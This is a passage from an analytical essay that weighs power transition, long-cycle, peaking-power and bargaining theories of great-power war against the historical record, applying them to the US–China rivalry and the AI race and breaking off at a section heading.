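Both measures risk being circular. A government that expects a war will arm and look for allies, whatever the quarrel is about. If researchers treat its weapons and treaties as signs of dissatisfaction, they will find that dissatisfied states go to war, but they will have shown only that states prepare for wars before fighting them. Calling the United States of 1900 satisfied because it did not fight Britain is a looser version of the same mistake.

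China today would count as dissatisfied on both measures. Its only formal ally is North Korea, while the United States has defence treaties with dozens of countries. China has also built up its forces quickly. But a Chinese government that was content with the rules and feared an American attack might have done the same.

A better measure of satisfaction would use something that governments do not choose in preparation for war. Susan Sample's *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction* (2018) uses national wealth, on the theory that countries that have grown rich under the existing order have less reason to overturn it. Wealth avoids most of the circularity, but it is a crude measure, since Germany was dissatisfied in 1914 despite being among the richest countries in Europe.

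The evidence that satisfaction matters is mixed. The three studies in Ray's table that measured whether both states were satisfied found no statistically significant effect. Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park tested the theory in 1997 with both economic output and CINC, and the strength of their support for it depended on which measure of power they used. The two measures have different faults, which also affect judgments about whether China is overtaking the United States.

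### Arms races between rivals

Research on arms build-ups is separate from power transition theory. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

Later studies only partly supported Wallace's finding. Like Houweling and Siccama, Wallace had counted a world war once for each pair of opponents. In 1983 Paul Diehl merged such disputes and used a different measure of build-ups. He found that about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that most of the wars had no build-up before them. In 1997 Sample found, as Wallace had, that build-ups made escalation more likely, though much less so after 1945.

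States that arm against each other are usually rivals already, so the rivalry might cause both the arms race and the war. To test this, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison (2005) compared rivals since 1816 that were in arms races with rivals that were not, and found that arms races still made disputes and wars more likely. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) found the added danger mainly in rivalries that had already lasted a long time, which would include the US–China rivalry.

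All these studies measure growth in military spending or forces. The AI race consists mostly of private companies building data centres and training models, and no one has tested whether that kind of competition has the same effect.

### Critics and replies

The political scientist John Vasquez argued in *When Are Power Transitions Dangerous?* (1996) that the theory explains too little. Half of Organski and Kugler's overtakings passed peacefully, and the evidence depends heavily on the two world wars. Vasquez thinks most wars begin with a dispute over territory, which the two sides make worse by forming alliances, arming and confronting each other repeatedly. On this account, a transition is fairly safe unless it adds to such a dispute. The dispute over Taiwan would therefore affect the risk of war more than the size of China's economy does.

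Power transition theorists reply that they never expected every overtaking to end in war, since a satisfied challenger has no reason to fight. The reply is fair, but it depends heavily on the measures of satisfaction. The theorists answered the complaint about too few cases by looking for more. Lemke argued that each region has its own small hierarchy, with a dominant state and challengers. He found that parity and dissatisfaction also raised the risk of war within these hierarchies, though less than among the great powers.

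DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the whole research programme by the philosopher Imre Lakatos's standard that a healthy programme makes new predictions, while a degenerating one only explains away its failures. They think the programme has generally been healthy and count Lemke's regional hierarchies as progress, but they see signs of degeneration in the programme's treatment of when wars happen, who starts them and why.

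In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow coded wars since 1648 by the motives of the states involved. He found that rising, great and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material gain and far more often for standing, and he concludes that the evidence gives power transition theory no support. That conclusion is too strong, because Organski's challengers want a place in international society that matches their strength, which is largely a matter of standing. Lebow's data count against the cost-benefit version of the theory more than against Organski's own description.

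The dispute over timing is harder to resolve. In 1958 Organski expected the challenger to attack before it had caught up. In 1980 he and Kugler found that the wars came after the challenger had overtaken the leading power. Later theorists treat the whole period of rough parity as dangerous, which covers both possibilities but makes the theory harder to refute. If the 1958 version is right, the risk of war between the United States and China is already high while China is still catching up. If the 1980 version is right, most of the risk would come after China had passed the United States, which may never happen.

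## Long-cycle theory: great wars recur at regular intervals

Long-cycle theorists think that states have fought over world leadership about once a century since 1494. They use this interval to forecast war, whereas a forecaster who follows Organski has to measure how close China has come to the United States. Two long-cycle theorists published timetables in which the present decade is dangerous.

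### Modelski's cycle of about a century

The political scientist George Modelski presented long-cycle theory at a congress in Edinburgh in 1976, according to E-International Relations' *Long Cycles and International Regimes*. William R. Thompson became his main collaborator. Modelski (1995) argues in *The Evolution of Global Politics* that one state at a time has led world politics for the past five centuries, and that states have competed for that position in "global wars". Rasler and Thompson define these as long wars between many states, over large territories, that help determine how the world is organized.

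| Global war | Leader afterwards | Defeated challenger | Years since the previous start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1494–1517 | Portugal | – | – |
| 1579–1609 | Dutch Republic | Spain | 85 |
| 1688–1713 | Britain | France | 109 |
| 1792–1815 | Britain | France | 104 |
| 1914–1945 | United States | Germany | 122 |

Each cycle has four phases, each lasting about a generation. The first is a global war. In the second, the world-power phase, the winner has most of the world's naval strength and writes the peace settlement. In the third, the threat that made other states accept its leadership fades, and the leader loses legitimacy. In the fourth, power disperses, rivals form opposing alliances, and the next war approaches. In the American cycle, the world-power phase ran from 1945 to 1973, the loss of legitimacy from 1973 to 2000, and the dispersal of power from 2000 to 2026.

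Modelski compares a global war to an election, because both decide who leads and with what programme. He also finds hope in the comparison, since voters change leaders without violence.

In Modelski's account, navies win global wars. Spain, France and Germany each had the strongest army in Europe at different times, but their enemies shut them out of the oceans. He says that every new leader held at least half of the world's sea power after its victory. In Thompson's figures, Britain's share was slightly lower, averaging 47 per cent between 1714 and 1750.

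Navies are expensive, so the leader also needs the industries that are transforming the world economy, such as cotton and steam in Britain. A large economy is not enough, because it may be stagnant. Modelski and Thompson argue in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* that each cycle of leadership contains two surges of innovation, and that these surges determine which state leads. Leaders also needed credit. Spain declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647, while the Dutch and the British learned to borrow cheaply. Borrowing helped states win wars, but the debts later weakened them.

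Modelski's account differs from Allison's in that no challenger on Modelski's list has won. Leadership passed from the Dutch to their British allies, Britain won a second term in 1815, and leadership later passed to the United States. By that precedent, the United States could also win a second term, and a China that resembled the earlier challengers would fight and lose. But Britain won its second term by fighting France for most of 23 years, so a second American term might not come peacefully.

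### Goldstein, Wallerstein and Gilpin

*Long cycles* (Goldstein 1988) links war to the economic waves of about fifty years that the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratieff described in the 1920s. It argues that when production grows quickly, governments compete for scarce resources and have more money to fight with, so the worst wars come late in the expansion. War then raises prices and drains the economy, and the cycle restarts after the economy recovers. Goldstein combined these waves with a slower rise and decline of hegemons, and thought a war over hegemony was most likely when a war-prone part of the wave coincided with a weak hegemon.

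Goldstein's hegemonic wars are those of 1618–48, 1793–1815 and 1914–45. According to his *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein used nearly the same list. For Wallerstein, a hegemon is a state whose firms outcompete everyone else's in production, commerce and finance at the same time. The Dutch (1625–72), the British (1815–73) and the Americans (1945–67) have each held this position, but only briefly. Wallerstein looked for huge land wars and Modelski for naval ones, so Wallerstein included the Thirty Years' War, which falls in the quiet part of Modelski's cycle. Wallerstein's three wars began 174 and 122 years apart. The two schools therefore disagree about how many great wars there were and how far apart they came, though both studied the same five centuries.

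Gilpin argues that hegemonic wars happen because the rules of the international order no longer match the distribution of power. This mismatch can build up quickly or slowly, so his theory gives no timetable for war. A forecaster using it would have to measure the mismatch between China's power and its place in the existing order, and could ignore the number of years since 1945.

### The published forecasts and what happened

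In *The Past and the Future*, Goldstein called 2000 to 2030 a "danger zone" for great-power war and put the highest risk in the 2020s. Modelski's 1995 table has the next contest for leadership starting in 2026. The table below compares these and other forecasts with events up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Record |
|---|---|
| Goldstein: strong growth from about 1995 to 2020 | Partly right. Growth was strong until the financial crisis of 2008, then slower in most rich countries. |
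| Goldstein: danger of great-power war from 2000 to 2030, highest in the 2020s | No great powers have fought each other directly. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started Europe's largest war since 1945. |
| Goldstein: rising prices from about 2010 to 2035 | Mixed. Inflation was low in the 2010s and jumped in 2021–22. |
| Modelski: new coalitions from 2000 to 2026, during a "democratic transition" | Mostly wrong on democracy. Freedom House, which scores political rights, recorded a global decline every year from 2006 to 2024. |
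| Modelski: a decision on world leadership from 2026 to 2050, by a "global war substitute" | Too early to judge. 2026 has brought neither a global war nor an agreed substitute. |
| Modelski's earlier work: the Soviet Union as the probable next challenger | Wrong. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. |
| Wallerstein: Japan and western Europe as contenders to succeed the United States | Wrong so far. China became the main contender. |

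The theorists were poor at predicting who would challenge the United States. Their dates are harder to fault, partly because their forecasts are so loose. Goldstein thought a hegemonic war was conceivable from about 2010 if American power declined quickly, but would probably not come until after 2050 if the decline was slow. He said he was "emphatically not making a prediction", only describing what would follow if the old pattern continued. Modelski's forecast is even vaguer, since either a global war or a peaceful alternative would fulfil it.

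Modelski deserves some credit for his forecast of American decline. In the early 1980s, when many scholars thought American leadership was ending, he predicted that American power would not disperse for decades. The Soviet collapse and the American dominance that followed fit his forecast better than theirs.

*Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (Mandle 2025) compares the United States with Britain between 1885 and 1914. The United States is declining on more measures of power than Britain was, but it is further ahead of its rival. China is rising faster than Germany did on every measure. Mandle's statistical projections cast doubt on whether China will approach parity with the United States in the coming decades. Mandle still considers a global war between the two possible in the near future because of misperception, American political divisions, regional wars and differences in military readiness.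 These are sensible worries, but none of them depends on the existence of a long cycle.

### How regular are the wars?

The gaps between the wars on Modelski's list are 85, 109, 104 and 122 years. If wars began at random, with the same chance every year, four gaps would be this even only about once in 300 tries. Anyone who accepts the list therefore has some reason to take the cycle seriously.

Even then, it would be of little use for forecasting. The gaps average 105 years, which would have put the next global war in 2019. But because there are only four gaps, the usual 95 per cent range for its start runs from about 1964 to 2074.

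The more serious problem is how the theorists arrived at five wars. If ten wars began on random dates over 481 years, a scholar could pick 252 different sets of five. The expected number of sets as evenly spaced as Modelski's would be 0.8, or 0.1 if they also had to cover as many years. With twenty wars, about six sets would be as even and as long. Goldstein reports in *Data Analysis 3* that the political scientist Jack Levy's catalogue lists 64 wars between great powers since 1495.

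Modelski and Thompson chose wars that decided who would lead, rather than choosing them by date, but this rule still leaves them a lot of discretion. They count the two world wars as a single global war, although twenty years of peace between the main powers separated them. Modelski argues that the main contenders, coalitions and issues stayed almost the same, which is reasonable for Germany and Britain but less so for Japan and Italy, which changed sides. Modelski and Thompson also leave out the Seven Years' War (1756–63), in which Britain and France fought on several continents. The rule can also be applied only after a war is over, because no one can tell before then whether it has settled world leadership.

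Levy's "Theories of General War" (1985) gives a different list. It includes wars in which a decisive victory could have given one state dominance or overthrown an existing leader, and in which most of the great powers took part in heavy fighting. Ten wars qualify, beginning in 1585, 1618, 1672, 1688, 1701, 1739, 1755, 1792, 1914 and 1939. The gaps between these dates range from 13 to 122 years, with an average of 39 and a standard deviation of 34, much as they would if the wars had begun at random.

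The choice of leaders is also disputable. Richard Rosecrance, who reviewed the theory in 1987, was an early sceptic. Portugal is the hardest leader to defend. It had 112 warships in 1512, the most of any state, but Mandle notes that it was poorer per head than Habsburg Spain, which took it over in 1580. Without Portugal and its war, Modelski has only three intervals between great wars.

Other researchers have studied the number of people killed in war each year instead of picking out a few great wars. The standard datasets agree poorly with one another, as Mansfield (1988) warned in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, but the annual figures cover enough time for a fifty-year cycle to repeat nine times.

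Nathaniel Beck tested Goldstein's data in "The Illusion of Cycles in International Relations" (1991) using spectral analysis, which splits a series into waves of different lengths and measures how much of its variation each accounts for. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares (2011), in *Cycles in Politics*, report that Beck found no strong wave of fifty years or any other length in the war series. Conybeare (1990), in *A random walk down the road to war*, had reached the same result with 481 years of data and concluded that war follows a random walk, in which each year's level is the previous year's plus an unpredictable change.

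Goldstein replied that Beck was wrong to look for fixed periods. He argued that a social cycle, unlike a planet's orbit, is a sequence of events that repeats at its own pace, so one cycle could take 40 years and the next 70. This definition keeps the idea that growth, war and inflation follow one another, but drops the claim that they recur at regular intervals. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave*, objects that almost any random process would count as a cycle under such a loose definition.

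Some later tests were more favorable to Goldstein. In *Weak Cycles, Length and Magnitude of War*, Conybeare allowed for uneven spacing and found a weak cycle with fifty years between peaks. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues used wavelets, a method that can detect a cycle present in only part of a series. They found a cycle of about sixty years, but only from the early 1700s to the mid-1800s, long enough for two or three repetitions. In the twentieth century they found one of about thirty years, which probably reflects little more than the interval between the two world wars. If cycles appear, change and disappear like this, a forecaster cannot know which one applies in 2026.

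Silverberg tested Modelski's side of the theory with an index of how concentrated naval power was in each year since 1494. He found no wave of about 110 years. The dates at which one navy counted as dominant also depended heavily on the threshold he chose.

He also offers a reason scholars keep finding cycles. In the naval series and many economic ones, slow swings are larger than fast ones, and high or low levels tend to persist. In a limited record of such a series, the strongest wave will appear to be about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of statistics and found waves of 50 to 60 years. This explains Kondratieff's waves better than Modelski's, since half of Modelski's five-century record is 250 years, much longer than his cycles.

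Silverberg thinks wars cluster more than they would by chance, but not on a schedule. Some sympathizers of cycle theory have moved toward his view. *War Cycles* still argues for several cycles in world politics, but accepts that "waves" or "tendencies" would be better words. If there were a real cycle, forecasters could raise their estimate of the risk of war in the late 2020s simply because 1914 was more than a century ago, but the evidence doesn't support doing that.

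### AI as the next leading industry

The part of the theory about leading industries does not depend on the timetable. In 1988 Goldstein expected the next leading sector to combine telecommunications, computers and perhaps biotechnology, and to start becoming established by the early 1990s. That was a good forecast, and AI is a natural extension of that sector. In Modelski and Thompson's terms, the country that pioneers AI and builds the world's largest AI companies, currently the United States, would be the favourite for the next term of leadership.

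*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, is the most serious recent attempt to apply this idea to AI, but it rejects much of the theory. Ding compares the leading-sector account with the history of three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, for example, but the United States became the strongest economy because it spread machine tools and standardized production across many industries. Ding expects AI to follow the same pattern, with the country that adopts it most widely gaining more than the one that invents it. Power would then shift over the decades in which AI spreads through the economy, and the date of the breakthrough would be a poor guide to when the danger of war is greatest.

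## The peaking-power thesis: a challenger is most dangerous when its growth stalls

Organski never fully explained why a challenger would fight at parity when it could wait a few years and fight from a stronger position. Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, and Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, think that a state with improving prospects usually does wait. They argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that the most dangerous challenger has risen fast, now expects to decline and feels surrounded by enemies. It still has the forces it built during the boom, but each year of delay would leave it weaker.

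### Why a stalled challenger might fight

*China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) set out the reasoning a year before the book. A long boom pays for a large military, makes leaders more ambitious, accustoms citizens to rising incomes and alarms other states. When growth slows, the leaders struggle to keep the public happy, and the alarmed states may already have formed a coalition against them. Expansion can then look like a way to gain resources, markets and popular support. Deng Xiaoping's advice that China hide its strength and bide its time made sense while China could expect its position to improve, but not for leaders who think it no longer will.

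Allison's rising power is dangerous because it is confident and feels entitled to more, which is nearly the opposite of Brands and Beckley's reason. If Chinese growth stalled for good, Allison would have grounds to lower his estimate of the risk of war, while Brands and Beckley would raise theirs for at least a decade. The political scientist Erik Gartzke agrees with Allison's logic here: "There can be no trap if there is no transition." Drezner quotes Gartzke in *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China* and thinks both arguments can be right. A stalled China has less reason to fight over world leadership, but pessimistic leaders take more risks.

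Charles Doran had already argued in his power cycle theory that the dangerous moments are turning points, when a state's relative power stops following its old trend. A 2018 essay in The American Interest had applied similar reasoning to countries that peak before achieving their ambitions.

### Beckley's slowdown cases

*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) studies fast-growing great powers of the past 150 years that went through a long slowdown. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an earlier Beckley paper from the same research, includes a country if its economy grew by at least 3.5 per cent a year for a decade or more and its average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Beckley found "nearly a dozen" such cases. In *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley 2023), he reports that none of these powers mellowed, most repressed dissent and expanded abroad, and some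 started down a path to major war.

The table shows the eight cases that he names in *Desperate Times*. The last column counts only wars against another great power.

| Slowing power | Response | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Broke strikes, raised tariffs, built a navy, fought Spain, annexed territory | No |
| Russia, around 1900 | Martial law, 170,000 troops in Korea and Manchuria | With Japan, 1904–05 |
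| Japan, 1920s and 1930s | Military rule, conquests in China | Second World War |
| Germany, between the world wars | Dictatorship, conquests in Europe | Second World War |
| France, 1970s | 14,000 troops and a dozen interventions in Africa | No |
| Japan, 1970s | Foreign investment, more ships and aircraft, longer sea patrols | No |
| Soviet Union, from the 1970s | Military coercion, in Beckley's classification | No |
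| Russia, from 2009 | Repression, pressure on neighbours, annexation of Crimea | No |

Three of the eight (38 per cent) fought another great power, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. The dates matter more than the average, because three of the four slowdowns before 1945 led to a great-power war and none of the four since did. Allison's list shows much the same pattern.

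The finding that every slowing power expanded is weaker than it sounds, because Beckley defines expansion so broadly. His definition covers both the Japanese conquest of Manchuria and Japanese purchases of foreign mines and real estate in the 1970s, and by that standard almost any large economy expands.

Beckley's explanation of why some cases turned violent is more useful. He points to two risk factors, closed foreign markets and a state that controls much of the economy. A government that owns or depends on large firms will protect them at home and help them seize markets abroad. If world trade is open, a slowing power can export and invest its way out of trouble. Japan fits this explanation, since it went to war when markets closed in the 1930s and relied mainly on trade and investment in the 1970s. But by then Japan also had a different constitution and American troops on its soil. With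 two risk factors and only about a dozen cases, many such alternative explanations can't be ruled out.

The comparison group is also a problem. Beckley's *Red Flags*, an outline of the project, describes a comparison between China and other fast-growing great powers that slowed. That can show which slowing powers became violent, but not whether slowing powers are more violent than those that keep growing. Some confident rising powers did fight. Prussia won three wars between 1864 and 1871 while its industry was booming, and Japan attacked China in 1894 and Russia in 1904 during its long rise. The 1904 war supports both sides of the argument, because Russia was slowing while Japan, which struck first, was rising.

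### Japan before 1941

Japan's economy grew by 6.1 per cent a year between 1904 and 1919 but by only 1.8 per cent in the 1920s, according to Brands and Beckley. That 70 per cent fall is well past Beckley's threshold. For most of the 1920s, Japan still cooperated with Britain and the United States on security in Asia. Then the Great Depression closed Japan's export markets, unemployment soared and farmers went bankrupt. The Soviet Union and Chiang Kai-shek's nationalists were challenging Japanese influence in China. The Japanese military gradually took over the government, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937.

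Japan's army wanted an empire that could supply itself, but the war in China made Japan more dependent on the United States, which sold it nearly all its imported oil. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Franklin Roosevelt cut off the oil. Japan had reserves for about two years at most. The United States was also building warships much faster, and Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent in 1944.

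Japan was still stronger in the Pacific. Its leaders could give up much of what they had conquered, or use their military advantage before it disappeared. General Hideki Tojo, who became prime minister that October, thought victory unlikely but saw no choice except to "close one's eyes and jump". In December, Japan bombed the American fleet at Pearl Harbor and attacked the Philippines and other territories across the western Pacific.

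This is strong evidence that a closing window can lead a state into a war it expects to lose, but weaker evidence that slow growth can. The slump came more than a decade before Pearl Harbor, and Japan's economy recovered early in the 1930s and grew quickly for most of that decade. The slump may help explain the invasion of Manchuria, but by 1941 Japan feared decline, and felt it had to act soon, because of the oil embargo and American rearmament, both of which its own conquests had largely provoked.

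### Slow growth or a closing window?

Brands and Beckley's other main example, Germany in 1914, has the same problem. Germany feared that Russia would soon outmatch it, but its own economy was still growing, and Beckley does not name it among his slowdown cases. They also get the order of events wrong when they write that Vladimir Putin invaded two neighbours while facing a severe slowdown after 2008. The attack on Ukraine in 2014 fits that description, but Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, at the end of a long boom and before the financial crisis had hit its economy.

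Slowdowns are also too common to be a strong warning sign of war. *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, a study of growth rates across countries, finds that very rapid growth is usually brief and ends with a return to the world average. Nearly every fast-growing country therefore eventually becomes a peaking power, and any war it fights late in its rise will probably come after a slowdown.

Dale Copeland's rival explanation fits Japan better. He argues that leaders find war more attractive when they expect to lose trade and investment. A fast-growing state facing an embargo would then be more dangerous than a stagnant one with secure markets. Reviewers debated his account in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable. Beckley accepts part of it, since he also counts closed markets as a risk factor, and he advises against a full technological embargo on China. Drezner notes that Beckley's 2023 article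 is more cautious than *Danger Zone* and that it also warns against symbolic gestures over Taiwan.

The argument also holds that leaders start wars to distract the public from a bad economy, but Chinese history offers little support for this. *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* (Fravel 2023) argues that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion, partly because the state has other ways to control protest. But Fravel also thinks that economic weakness makes them more sensitive to outside challenges, and that they might lash out to warn others not to take advantage of them. If Fravel is right, a slowdown would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous without making China more likely to attack unprovoked.

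### Has China peaked?

Brands and Beckley base their case on China's economic and demographic trends. China's official growth rate fell from 14 per cent in 2007 to 6 per cent in 2019, and they cite studies that put the true rate nearer 2 per cent. Productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.3 per cent a year between 2008 and 2019. Total debt passed 300 per cent of GDP. Between 2020 and 2050, they expect China to lose 200 million people of working age and gain 200 million pensioners. In *Peak China?*, Agee (2025) adds that China's restrictive immigration policy does little to relieve the shortage of workers, though automation and AI might make up for some of it.

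China's official growth figures do not quite meet Beckley's definition of a slowdown. Growth averaged about 9.6 per cent a year from 2006 to 2015 and about 5.5 per cent from 2016 to 2025, a fall of roughly 43 per cent, when the definition requires 50. China would easily meet it if the true growth rate is much lower than the official one, as Beckley believes. He argued in *The End of China's Rise & the Future of Global Order* (Beckley 2024) that China was already shrinking relative to the United States.

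Whether China is peaking depends heavily on which growth statistics are right. If China grows by 5 per cent a year and the United States by 2.5 per cent, China's economy will grow by about 27 per cent relative to America's in a decade. If China's true growth rate is 2 per cent, its economy will shrink by about 5 per cent relative to America's. The economist Nicholas Lardy, in *China Is Still Rising* (2024), thinks the rise continues. He attributes China's recent fall relative to the United States in dollar terms largely to American inflation and the exchange rate, not to a collapse in real growth.

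Forecasters have become less confident that China's economy will overtake America's. According to The Economist (2023), Goldman Sachs predicted in about 2011 that this would happen in 2026, but later moved the date to 2035. Capital Economics, a research firm, expected China's output to peak at 90 per cent of America's in 2035 and never overtake it. Organski's followers and Beckley would both expect trouble from such a slowdown, because China would stop gaining on the United States while still inside the parity band.

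Predictions that China has peaked have been wrong before, and GZERO Media's *Has China's power peaked?* points out that books and articles have made them every few years for decades. Brands and Beckley wrote in 2021 that every country with anything close to China's debt growth or productivity losses had gone on to suffer at least one "lost decade" of near-zero growth. China's official growth rate has since been about 5 per cent in most years. In an interview with Tufts Now (2026), Beckley still stressed China's debt and its dependence on imported oil and foreign customers, but also said that nobody does mass manufacturing better. In *Underestimating China* (2025), Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who both worked on China policy under President Biden, consider China's industrial scale a lasting advantage.

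China's position in technology has changed too. In *Desperate Times*, Beckley wrote that China imported 80 per cent of its computer chips and held small shares of most high-technology markets. Agee finds Chinese firms competing worldwide in electric vehicles and green technology, though he thinks political control may yet stifle them. CSIS estimates that the United States leads China in AI by only months, which is hard to explain if China has lost its ability to innovate.

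Population decline is the strongest argument that China's power is peaking. The population has fallen every year since 2022, and no policy can quickly increase the number of adults. But Beckley overstates the speed of the decline. He cites estimates that the population could halve within about 30 years. Even if no more children were born, deaths of about 15 million a year would reduce it by only a third in that time.

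Ageing is also too slow to create a deadline like the one Japan faced when it expected to run out of oil in about two years. Losing 200 million workers over 30 years means losing less than 1 per cent of the workforce each year, so a Chinese leader who put off a war over Taiwan from 2027 to 2029 would give up very little. A sudden blow, such as a blockade or a rapid American advance in military AI, would put China much closer to Japan's position than ageing does.

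The thesis also requires Chinese leaders to believe that they are running out of time. Medeiros, a China specialist who served in the Obama White House, sees little evidence that Xi does. He thinks Xi expects China to achieve "national rejuvenation" by 2049 and regards the United States as the country in terminal decline. The China Leadership Monitor likewise reports that China's leaders reject the idea of a peak. Beckley replies that their private behaviour shows less confidence. He cites Xi's internal speeches about a Soviet-style collapse, the ban on negative economic news and the wealthy Chinese who have moved money and children abroad. These are signs of anxiety about keeping power at home, which is different from believing that China's military chances will soon get worse.

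### The forecast for the 2020s

Beckley told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window this decade for military action against Taiwan, because American and Taiwanese forces had not adapted to China's strategy. In *Desperate Times*, he expected the rivalry to be sharpest in the 2020s. He thought economic troubles might lead China to moderate its aims by the 2030s.

China has kept up military pressure on Taiwan, and it clashed with the United States over trade in 2025. In July, an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warned that war in the Middle East had tied down American forces and used up their munitions, and that a peaking China might strike while it could. But by December 2026 China had not attacked Taiwan, and Xi and Trump had met three times that year.

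The state of China's military is one reason it might not attack. *The Shadow of the Thucydides Trap after China's Fifth Plenum* (2026), from IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes a Communist Party meeting in late October at which Xi purged senior officials. More than half came from the top of the armed forces, and analysts concluded that a conflict over Taiwan had become less likely in the near term. A leader who distrusts his generals has a good reason to wait, even if the economy is slowing. Agee adds that a failed invasion could destabilize the regime.

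The year 2027 still worries planners in the United States and China because an American admiral suggested in 2021 that China might be able to invade Taiwan by about then. The date is an estimate of when Chinese forces could attempt an invasion, and is little evidence of whether Xi would order one.

Five years without a war are only slight evidence against Brands and Beckley's argument. If it implied a 5 per cent chance of war each year, the chance of peace from 2022 to 2026 would be 77 per cent. A sceptic who put the annual risk at 1 per cent would give peace a 95 per cent chance, which is only about 1.2 times as high.

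## Bargaining theory: why a fast shift in power can cause war

Brands and Beckley argue that a stalled challenger attacks because it expects to be weaker later. It could instead use its remaining strength to bargain for a good settlement, and its rivals would have reason to offer one, since a war would hurt them too. Bargaining theorists' main explanation for why such settlements sometimes fail between rising and declining powers is that a fast shift in power, unlike a slow one, may leave no room for a deal.

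### Why two states fight when both lose by it

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand, without fighting, on whatever outcome the war would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war and illustrates it with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

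The earlier arithmetic about Organski's challenger leaves this puzzle unsolved. The challenger fought at parity because it expected to gain more from war than from leaving things alone. But the leader could have offered it part of what it wanted, and both would have avoided the losses of war. A theory of war therefore has to explain why no such offer succeeded.

Private information is one possible reason. A government knows more than its rival about its own army and willingness to fight, and it can get better terms by exaggerating both. If each state in the example were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Before 1904, most Russian leaders underrated Japan's army. Japan could not easily correct them, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

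Some stakes are also hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, since governments can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if a city can't be divided, two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway.

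That is an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their agreements. Powell thinks commitment problems explain some wars better than private information does. In 1939, for example, Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty had been the cause, that growing certainty should have made war less likely.

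### Fear of a worse peace

Shifting power creates a commitment problem because the terms of a settlement depend on who would win a war. A rising state would like to promise not to demand more once it is stronger, to avoid being attacked while it is weak. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would prefer such a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless later. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

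In Fearon's version, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. He gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if it had controlled the oil of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, it could have demanded much more from the United States. The argument holds even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken about the other, which distinguishes it from Allison's account of pride and fear.

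Powell developed the argument in his 1999 book *In the Shadow of Power* and showed in 2006 that it applies to more than economic growth. For example, if attacking first brings a large advantage, a government that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike, which Powell treats as a very fast shift in power. Fearon is sceptical that a first-strike advantage causes wars by itself, because the European states of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons.

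### A worked example

A simple model, close to Fearon's, shows why speed matters. Two states divide a prize worth 1 every year. The declining state would win a war this year with probability *p*, and a war next year with probability *p* − Δ. The winner takes the whole prize in every later year. War costs the declining state *c* a year, as a share of the prize. The weight that it puts on next year compared with this year is δ, a number between 0 and 1. It fights now if

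*p* − *c* > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, *p* − Δ − *c*).

The left side is what the declining state can expect from war, as a yearly average. The right side is the most it can expect from peace. The rising state can hand over at most the whole prize this year, and this year has a weight of 1 − δ in the average. From next year on, it will concede only enough to prevent a war, which is *p* − Δ − *c*, or nothing if the declining state would by then lose more from a war than it could expect to win.

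With δ = 0.9, *p* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.2, war is worth 0.5. The table shows the share the rising state would have to concede this year to keep the peace.

| Fall in the chance of victory (Δ) | Value of war now | Best value of peace | Share needed this year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.68 | Peace |
| 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Borderline |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.40 | War |

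With a fall of 0.10, the rising state would have to give up 1.4 times the whole prize this year, which it cannot do. As long as *p* − Δ − *c* is positive, the condition for war simplifies to

Δ > (1 − δ)(1 − *p* + *c*) / δ,

which here is 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.056.

The same test applies each year if the decline continues. A state that loses 0.02 a year for five years never has reason to fight, although it ends up as weak as one that loses 0.10 at once. The peaceful rise of the United States past Britain fits this pattern. It took decades, and Britain made repeated concessions along the way.

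If *c* is larger than *p*, war has negative value for the declining state, and no shift in power can make it worthwhile. With these numbers, *c* = 0.6 is already enough to guarantee peace, because war is then worth no more to that state than holding the whole prize for one year. Nuclear weapons might raise *c* this far.

### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

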